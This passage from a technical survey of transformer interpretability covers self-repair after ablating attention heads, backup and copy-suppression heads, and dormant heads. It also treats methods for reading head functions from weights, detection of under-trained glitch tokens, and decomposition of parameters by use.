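| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.818 | 0.829 |

Each average covers all 16 pairings of four layers, including each layer with itself, so the average difference between distinct layers is about a third larger than these figures. The diffusion model again did better when its early layers lost more weights, and the other model generally did better when its later layers lost more. Neither small model had a dominant channel like LLaDA's, so that channel is not the only reason for the reversal. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, but they share an architecture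 and training data, so it is the most direct evidence that the training objective influences where redundancy forms.

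## Does a harmless removal show that a component did nothing?

Removing a head or a layer changes the input to every later component. If the resulting changes in those components' outputs compensate for the removal, it looks harmless even though the removed component contributed a lot to the model's output. Researchers call this compensation "self-repair".

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first well-documented case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

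The model has 144 heads, each labeled by its layer and its position within that layer, counting from zero. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do the most to raise the score directly. Wang and colleagues named them name mover heads because they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to the name but lower its logit.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages over similar sentences about other people. The score fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The team picked the eight with the most direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had resembled the name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied the wrong name.

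They suggested that dropout was responsible. This training method randomly zeroes parts of the network, which rewards a model for tolerating missing parts.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair does not require dropout during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top token through the residual stream, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

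For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the feed-forward blocks.

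A small mathematical model from the same paper describes two cases that ablation cannot distinguish, because removing the component leaves the total unchanged in both. Suppose a component outputs $x$, which normally equals some signal $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the total is $y=x+f$. In the first case, $f=-x$, so the total is always zero and the signal never reaches the output. In the second, $f$ is zero when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is missing, so the total is always $u$.

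### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary training text. Their definition is

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and resample ablation reduces that contribution to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

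Using this measure, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of many late heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect on a given token did not clearly predict how much the logit would change when the head was removed. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all the self-repair, and they identified two that each explain part of it.

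### Repair by normalisation

The first mechanism needs no response from any head or neuron. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. If removing a head shortens the stream, the scale falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with nothing after it but the normalisation,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

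The toy model with two identical heads is an extreme case. Deleting one head shortens the model's stream from $(3,-3)$ to $(1,-1)$, so $S/S'=3$. The logit of "cold" is 1, and each head's direct effect is $2/3$. The formula gives $2\times1-3\times\tfrac23=0$, so the repair is complete.

In real models, a much smaller change in scale is enough to matter, because the correct token's logit is usually far larger than any one head's contribution. If removing a head that contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 also lowers the scale by 2%, the logit drops by about 0.20 instead of 0.5.

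Rushing and Nanda tested head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, this change in scale made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat that figure as rough, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100. The lower cap raises the average by counting as zero the tokens where normalisation made the loss of direct effect worse, and the upper cap lowers it.

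### Repair by releasing an opponent

In the second mechanism, a later component counteracts an earlier one. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron, in response, subtracts $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the head's direct effect was $x$.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in the last feed-forward block. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most to the removal of head 30.8 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. However, they chose that neuron separately for each token from 11,008 candidates, and many others changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out. The strongest response can therefore overstate how much of the net repair comes from a few neurons. The neurons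 involved also differed between prompts.

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, one of the negative name movers, is a better understood example of a head that works against the model's prediction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* what it does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once tend to recur. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained. The head therefore has a use in the intact model that is unrelated to repair.

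One experiment measured how much copy suppression contributes to self-repair by ablating the name movers and comparing each later head's contribution to the correct name before and after. A head whose contribution rises from $-1.0$ to $-0.2$ supplies 0.8 of repair, even though it still lowers the name's score. The two negative heads supplied 39% of the total repair.

The backup heads repair the output in another way. The name movers' copying of "Mary" reduces the backups' attention to that name, so when the name movers are removed, the backups attend to it more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that encodes the name in the output vocabulary from the name movers' output. This made little difference to most of the backups, so they must rely on other information in that output.

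*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a similar division in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and copy suppression faded almost to nothing. When they removed the retrieval heads' output only from what selected later heads read directly, the suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not respond. The backup heads in this model evidently react to a change that reaches them through other components.

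"Backup" may be a misleading name for these heads, since Rushing and Nanda found that, on more general text, GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names while the model is intact. They suggest that many components perform overlapping tasks, and that each reduces whatever error the earlier ones have left. Under this hypothesis, a later head would do a task whenever an earlier head had not already done it. As evidence against the hypothesis, they mention that heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to undergo self-repair.

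### Was the compensation there all along?

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that components that appear to compensate for an ablation respond to the ablated component just as they did in the intact model. Their response is proportional to the signal that component carries, and the ablation changes only that signal.

In their main task, a model classifies a statement as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. The score is the margin between the average logits of the right and wrong answer words. In each of four models, one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, account for a little over half of the total margin.

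They alter the core by measured amounts instead of just deleting it. On the dose scale introduced earlier, setting a core neuron's activation to $v$ gives a dose of $\lambda(v)=2(m-v)/\Delta$, where $m$ is the average of its activations on a statement and its partner, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's. The intact model is at $+1$, and the partner's activation is at $-1$. At each dose they take a later neuron or direction $r$, replace its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, and measure how much of the margin disappears. This is $r$'s contribution, $E_r$. It is positive if $r$ supports the right answer and negative if $r$ opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues find that, between doses of $-1$ and $+1$,

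$$E_r(\lambda)\approx \text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes regardless of the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$'s contribution depends on the core. If the slope is negative, $r$ is a counterweight, which supports the right answer less as the core's signal grows. If the slope is positive, $r$ is a relay, which passes some of the signal on.

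If a core neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and $-1$ on its false partner, then $m=1$ and $\Delta=-4$, so zero ablation gives a dose of $2\times(1-0)/(-4)=-0.5$. One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B has a fitted intercept of about $-1.79$ and a slope of about $-1.16$. It contributes $-1.79-1.16=-2.95$ in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and $-1.79+0.58=-1.21$ at a dose of $-0.5$. According to the law, the counterweight follows the same straight line at both doses, but someone who compared only the two contributions would see a gain of 1.74 and might conclude that the ablation had activated a backup.

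In the earlier example with activations of 3 and 1, zero ablation gave a dose of $-2$, which is outside the range where the law holds. The responses level off beyond $-1$.

| Model | Directions tested | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

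Of the 81 directions, 68 had reliable slopes (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Seven of the other 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold.

The held-out column tests the shape of the response. A component that switched on only after the core's signal failed would stay at its resting level at first, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to responses at doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$, then measured the responses at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses. But both new doses lie between fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict the responses there fairly well, and a quadratic through the same three points predicted them considerably better than the line did. The result is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear.

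Normalisation could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the contributions that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because swapping in a partner's activation leaves a vector of similar size in the residual stream, whereas an ordinary ablation usually reduces the stream's norm. The counterweights behaved similarly in the base versions of the four models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

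The law may explain some of the noise in earlier measurements. In the true-or-false task, resample ablation gives a dose near $+1$, which changes almost nothing, when the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, and a dose near $-1$ when it comes from the opposite kind. The measured repair would then vary from draw to draw even if every slope were fixed. Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's experiment on general text, so it is unknown how much of that noise the law explains.

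### How far the dose law reaches

A negative slope means only that the part of a direction's contribution that depends on the core works against the core. The direction's total contribution can still support the right answer. For example, one counterweight in Mistral has an intercept of 0.302 and a slope of $-0.083$, so it supports the right answer in the intact model by about 0.22.

The counterweights also differ greatly in importance. At a dose of $-1$, the most prominent one in Gemma offset about a fifth of the margin that the change to the core removed, while the one in Llama offset about 1%. Llama's counterweights fit the law best, but they can explain very little of why its answers survive.

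Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "lie", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other neurons. All the measurements on the four models come from one task and were taken at a single answer word.

The test on GPT-2 Small avoids the selection problem because it uses heads Wang and colleagues had already listed. Ahmad and colleagues altered name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten listed heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, $-0.886$, and the next steepest was $-0.127$. A name mover that makes the backups attend less to "Mary" would produce negative slopes like these, so the law is compatible with the mechanism that McDougall and colleagues described.

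Of the other three heads, 11.10 had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the signal. The remaining two, 10.1 and 10.6, are documented backups, but their slopes were indistinguishable from zero, so the law doesn't explain why they influenced the answer in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results don't rule out the true backups they argue against, components that switch on only after an ablation. The count of seven also depends somewhat on the method. All ten heads had reliable slopes when the replacement values were chosen another way, and leaving the intact model out of the fit changed which heads passed.

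The dose law is the best account so far of how particular compensators respond, and it explains their responses without assuming a deliberate repair system. But it has not yet replaced the view that self-repair has several causes.

### Heads that are idle on the test text

A removal can also be harmless because the component does nothing on the text the researcher chose, even if it does something on other text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* tested this in Llama-2-7B by zeroing the output of head 25 of layer 16, which acts as a sink head on Wikipedia but not on code. This barely changed the loss on Wikipedia but clearly raised it on code from GitHub.

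The paper reproduces the pattern in a one-layer model, where it is easy to check what each component does. The training data are sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. The trained model handles the ordinary characters with its feed-forward block and the copying with its single attention head. Zeroing the head did not change the loss on ordinary characters, but it made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing. On a test set without triggers, removing the head would therefore have seemed harmless, even though the model needs it for copying.

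Even when a test set includes different kinds of text, the average loss can obscure a head's effect on one of them. If removing a head raises the loss only on code, by 0.2, and code makes up 5% of the test tokens, the average rises by just 0.01. Researchers therefore need to report the loss separately for each kind of text. The same concern applies to counts of inactive heads, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues counted them separately for each input.

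### Two components that each suffice

Two components can also do the same job at the same time, even though either one alone would be enough. This is called an OR gate, and unlike in self-repair, neither component has to change when the other is removed.

Wang and colleagues use this case to show how an explanation can pass an obvious test and still be incomplete. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if either does. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ can show that it performs the task on its own. To expose the omission, one removes the same set of components $K$ from the proposed circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compares the scores $F$ of what remains:

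$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|.$$

If the explanation is complete, the difference in performance between the proposed circuit $C$ and the full model should be small after removing any subset $K$ of $C$ from both. When $C=K=C_1$, the removal leaves nothing in the proposed circuit, but the model still succeeds through $C_2$.

The researchers' own circuit for GPT-2 Small did not fully pass their test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small differences. A search that built up the worst subset one component at a time found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score, even though they had already found the backup heads.

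*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search that needs less computation, for cases in which some of the important components are already known. It removes those first and then measures how much more each remaining head matters. The researchers tested how well this ranking picked out the eight documented backups in GPT-2 Small, using a score that is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The conditional ranking scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ranking the heads by ordinary single ablation. But the method needs a good starting set, and that set will omit both members of a redundant pair if a researcher has dismissed them because removing either alone does no harm.

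### What an ablation establishes

A single ablation supports a statement about the whole model: on these texts, with this replacement value and with all later components free to respond, the score changed by this much. Someone who plans to delete that one component and use the model on similar text needs exactly this number. It is not enough to conclude that the component did nothing. A few further measurements can narrow down why a removal was harmless:

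| Measurement | Result | Likely reason the removal was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the component's output in the intact model | Near zero | It was idle on this text |
| Loss on other kinds of text | Rises after removal | The first test did not use it |
| Direct effect in the intact model | Large | Later components or normalisation offset the loss |
| The same removal with later outputs and the final scale held fixed | Harmful | Self-repair |
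| Removal together with similar components | Far worse than the single removals combined | They are duplicates or backups |

The direct effect measures only what a component contributes to the output without passing through later components. A head that affects the output only through later heads can have a direct effect near zero and still be essential, so a low value alone does not show that the head is unimportant.

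A harmful removal is easier to interpret when several replacement values give the same result, because this shows that the intact model depends on the component's output, at least on that text. The damage still understates the component's contribution if later components compensate for part of the loss. In GPT-2 Small, the 5% drop from removing the three name movers together is therefore a poor measure of how much those heads contribute to predicting "Mary" when they are present.

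## What can be read from a head's weights alone?

Every ablation result depends on the texts the researcher chose, and a head that is inactive on Wikipedia can be essential on code. A head's weights are the same for every text, so if researchers could read its function from them, they would not have to search for the text that makes the head active. The singular values of a matrix show how strongly it acts along each direction but not what the directions mean, so researchers also need a way to link directions to words.

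### A head as a table of word pairs

The vocabulary supplies that link. Elhage and colleagues used it to read the weights of small attention-only models, and Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended it to all the weight matrices of a full transformer. For a head's OV matrix, the projection is

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U.$$

Each row $e_s$ of $E$ is the embedding of vocabulary entry $s$. The matrix $U$ produces the logits and has one column $u_t$ for each entry $t$. The number $M_{st}=e_sW_{OV}u_t$ estimates how much the head raises the logit of $t$ when it attends to $s$. The estimate leaves out normalisation and biases. It also assumes that the vector at $s$ still resembles the token's embedding when it reaches the head.

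For example, take a model with two channels and three words, whose embeddings are $(1,0)$ for "hot", $(0,1)$ for "cold" and $(-1,-1)$ for "the", and let $U=E^{\top}$. A head with $W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ gives this table:

| Attended word | "hot" | "cold" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| "cold" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| "the" | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, so the head promotes whatever word it attends to, which makes it a copying head. With $W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$, the first row becomes $(0,2,-2)$ and the second $(2,0,-2)$, so the head promotes "cold" when it attends to "hot" and vice versa.

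Dar and colleagues project the QK matrix in a similar way, with embeddings on both sides, to estimate which words attend to which. Strictly, reading the input side of a matrix requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but they found that the transpose works better than an exact inverse when a person reads only the top few words of each list.

### Testing the tables against behaviour

A real table is too large to inspect by eye. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries gives 2.5 billion word pairs per head. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, therefore tested each head for 20 chosen relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. If $D_R$ is a list of word pairs that have relation $R$, a head's score is

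$$\phi_R(M)=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf 1\big[t\text{ is among the }k\text{ largest entries of row }s\big].$$

$k$ was 10 for most relations (25 in Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they set after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. An unrelated target would be among the top $k$ only about once in 5,000 pairs. To find heads that suppress a word, they applied the same test to $-M$.

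They first checked whether the scores predict what heads output when the model runs. They gave six models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded whether each head's output at the last word promoted the target, here "London". In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the weight-based and output-based scores was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.44 to 0.49 for linking companies to products or works to locations. For a word's last letter, it was 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when the head could attend normally. Both calculations use the same OV matrix, so the forced-attention experiment mainly tests whether the word's vector still resembles its embedding at that depth.

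The second test is more demanding. Elhelo and Geva ranked heads by their score for a relation, set the outputs of up to 150 of the highest-ranked heads to zero, and asked questions that require the relation. They compared this with removing equally many random heads, and with the effect on questions about other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy, intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after removing relation heads |
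|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Year to next year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90%, 92% |
| Copying any word | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

The weights therefore identify heads that the model needs for a specific task, at least as a group. The selectivity is strong for capitals and weaker for comparatives. The drops were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models, but they still exceeded those of both controls for 9 of 11 relations.

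The method also recovered the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small by running the model. It identified 25 more heads in the same model that perform similar operations. These may be heads that seem useless on one task because the model uses them for a different one.

Many heads met the threshold for several relations. In GPT-2-XL, 38% of the classified heads fell into more than one of the four broad categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1-70B. Some of this overlap may come from how the relations were measured. The embeddings of "fast" and "faster" are similar, so a head that copies "fast" will tend to promote "faster" too, and could qualify as a comparative head even if it has no separate mechanism for comparatives.

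To find functions that weren't on a predefined list, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 words that each head's OV matrix amplifies most and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in what the head maps them to. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2-XL and Pythia 6.9B. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present in 80% of the cases they checked. GPT-4o found patterns in a much smaller share of heads in early layers, which may compute functions that can't be expressed as pairs of words.

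### Directions that connect two heads

Many heads affect the output only through later heads, and a table of words can miss that role. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for how strongly a later matrix $W_2$ reads what an earlier one $W_1$ writes:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}.$$

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that in GPT-2 Small this score is mostly noise. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Their remedy was to split the earlier head's OV matrix into its singular components, $s_ku_kv_k^{\top}$, and score each one separately. A component writes only along $v_k$, so its score simplifies to

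$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\lVert v_k^{\top}W_{QK}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F}.$$

The singular value cancels, so the score measures only how strongly the later head's queries read that direction. A random direction in 768 channels would score about $1/\sqrt{768}=0.036$.

Merullo and colleagues applied this method to the name task that Wang and colleagues traced, in which "John" appears twice and the right answer is "Mary". Four inhibition heads steer name mover head 9.9 away from "John". One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components, whereas the highest of 64 normally distributed scores would typically be about 2.4 above. Merullo and colleagues use "communication channel" to mean such a direction in the residual stream, not a single coordinate.

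They then set one singular value at a time to zero and measured how much more attention head 9.9 paid to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3. When they placed a scaled vector along a component of head 8.10, the vector's sign determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of what the name was. The direction therefore encodes a name's position, which projecting it onto the vocabulary would not have revealed.

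They found no comparable direction between previous-token heads and the keys of the heads that use their output. The method worked best when they already knew one pair of heads that communicate. From that pair, they could use the weights to find most of the other heads in the circuit.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore singular values altogether. Each of a head's weight matrices spans a subspace of $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. If $B$ and $B'$ are orthonormal bases of two such subspaces, the projection kernel is

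$$\mathrm{PK}=\lVert B^{\top}B'\rVert_F^2,$$

which counts the shared dimensions if every dimension is either shared or perpendicular. In GPT-2 Small it can range from 0 to 64. Their formula for random subspaces gives a mean of $64^2/768=5.33$ and a standard deviation of only 0.11, so this measure comes with its own null baseline. Even the most random-looking comparisons between real matrices had a visibly different spread, though, so a value a few standard deviations from the mean is weak evidence of a connection.

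They compared measures by ranking pairs of heads with each one and checking how well the ranking picked out the 36 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads with known roles in the name task. A random ranking would score about 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395, while the composition score of whole matrices averaged 0.265, barely better than chance. They did not compare the kernel with the scores of single components, which had already fixed much of the problem. The kernel also does not show what a head does. It identified head 4.7 as a hub connected to many others, but they had to run the model to learn that the head attends mostly to its own position.

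### Why singular vectors might mean something

The singular vectors of a matrix don't necessarily match the features a model uses, meaning the properties of text that it represents as directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined when to expect a match. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and to attend when one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors paired with that value matched the two chosen features.

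They prove a more general result for a head that responds to a single pair of features. If the columns of $X$ are the features that can appear in the query token and $x_1$ is the one the head responds to, the singular vector is proportional to $(XX^{\top})^{-1}x_1$. This equals $x_1$ up to scale if the features are spread evenly over all directions, but otherwise it can differ considerably. With features $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(1,1)$, the formula gives $(1,-1)$, which is 45 degrees from $x_1$ and perpendicular to $x_2$. This vector is good for detecting $x_1$ because it ignores $x_2$, but it is a poor estimate of $x_1$ itself.

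Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, use singular vectors to describe a head as a set of gates. Leaving out scaling and position, the attention score between a query token with vector $h$ and a key token with vector $h'$ is

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(h\cdot\hat q_i)(\hat k_i\cdot h'),$$

where $\hat q_i$ and $\hat k_i$ are the singular vectors of the QK matrix and $\lambda_i$ its singular values. Both tokens must match the same pair for that term to be large. How much the head then writes depends on how well $h'$ matches the input directions of the OV matrix.

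A language model labeled the top three directions of every head in Llama-3.2-1B, based on text that activates those directions. For head 25 of layer 11, one query direction responded to words about festivals, and the paired key direction responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. When "pumpkin" appears after "Halloween" in a text, this head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened the attention. But the head's strongest pair of directions had labels about places and abbreviations, so naming the head after Halloween would be misleading.

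The labels for the festival pair scored 0.96 and 1.00 at predicting which passages activate the directions, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. Cho and colleagues warn against treating such scores as proof, because automated labelling can produce plausible explanations even for random directions. The ablation is better evidence. The labels also came from running text through the model, so this method gets the directions from the weights but needs text to interpret them.

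### Where inspection works well: under-trained tokens

Weight inspection is most reliable when theory predicts what the unusual weights should look like and a direct test can confirm the prediction. Both conditions hold for tokens that hardly ever appear in a model's training data. Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer from different text than they train the model on. A username that is common in the tokenizer's text can get its own token but be nearly absent from the model's training data. These "glitch tokens", of which " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known, can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text.

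*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) detects under-trained tokens from their embedding rows. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, the input row of a token that never appears in training gets no gradient. The row stays near its small initial value or shrinks toward zero under weight decay, so an unusually small norm suggests that the token was under-trained.

Many models use one matrix for both purposes. In that case, training still changes the rows of unseen tokens, because at every step it lowers their probability as possible outputs. This pushes all of them in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, call the result $u_{\text{ref}}$, and compute for each token

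$$C_i=1-\frac{E_i\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

A value near zero marks the token as possibly under-trained. The method then tests the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make a model output almost any normal token with high probability. It confirms a token as under-trained if the token's probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

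OLMo v1.7 7B has public training data, which made it possible to check the method against actual token counts. The indicators correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in that data, across the whole range from never to billions of times. Running the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were among the 993 top candidates. More than one in six candidates was under-trained, compared with about one in 3,000 of the other tokens.

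A comparison between models supports the explanation. Pythia 6.7B and its tokenizer were trained on the same text collection, and only 14 of the model's 993 candidates were confirmed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and more than twelve times as many of its candidates were confirmed.

An embedding row is unusually easy to interpret because it belongs to one known token, whereas the weights inside a head are not tied to particular tokens.

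### Large weights with no useful role

A large weight between two components may do nothing useful, even when researchers know exactly what both components represent. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Anthropic study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, shows this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. The researchers replaced the feed-forward block with 4,096 more interpretable features and multiplied out the matrices between every pair of tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights". The projection $M$ of an OV matrix consists of such weights.

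The model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 channels, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If the vectors were random, the cosines between them would have a standard deviation of $1/16$, and each token's cosine with its closest neighbor would be over 0.2. Real models can arrange their vectors better, but some unintended connections remain. On the direct path from input to output, the strongest weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

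The study separates two properties of a weight. Its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when it is removed. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output, for better or worse:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and $p$ the model's probabilities. For a weight that adds $a$ to only one logit, the variance is $a^2p(1-p)$. Adding 3 to a word with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045, while adding 1 to a word with a probability of 0.3 has one of 0.105. The first weight is three times as large and matters over two thousand times less.

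A virtual weight's size sometimes indicated whether it was helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promoted Chinese characters and were helpful. But helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the less effective ones included harmful weights.

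Filtering did not make the model readable. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Transformer Circuits Thread estimates that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

This affects some readings of heads more than others. Elhelo and Geva's relation scores combine many word pairs, and accidental connections are unlikely to favour the right capital for 15% of countries. A striking entry in a single row of $M$ is much weaker evidence, because it may be accidental, like "utions".

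### Splitting the weights by use

If one head has several functions and one function can involve several heads, the head may be the wrong unit to read. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, Goodfire, 2026) divides each weight matrix into pieces according to when the model needs them. Each piece is the product of two vectors, like a singular component, but the pieces do not have to be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions.

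The method works as follows:

1. It writes every matrix as a sum of such pieces plus a small remainder.
2. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1.
3. The method multiplies each piece by some number between $g$ and 1, so a necessary piece stays intact and an unnecessary one can take any strength.
4. Training penalises changes in the model's output, both for random choices of these numbers and for choices an adversary makes to cause the most damage. It also penalises marking many pieces as necessary.

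Ordinary ablation can miss two pieces that cancel each other, because removing both is harmless even though removing either one alone is not. The third step tests the pieces at many different strengths, which exposes the cancellation, so the method marks both as necessary.

In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 active pieces, with an average of 205 necessary at any one token. In the second attention layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. They are necessary at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had it. The overlap between what these heads' OV matrices read was close to or below that of random matrices, so the heads were not simple duplicates. Another query piece, which responds to verbs in phrases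 such as "there is", was concentrated in two heads.

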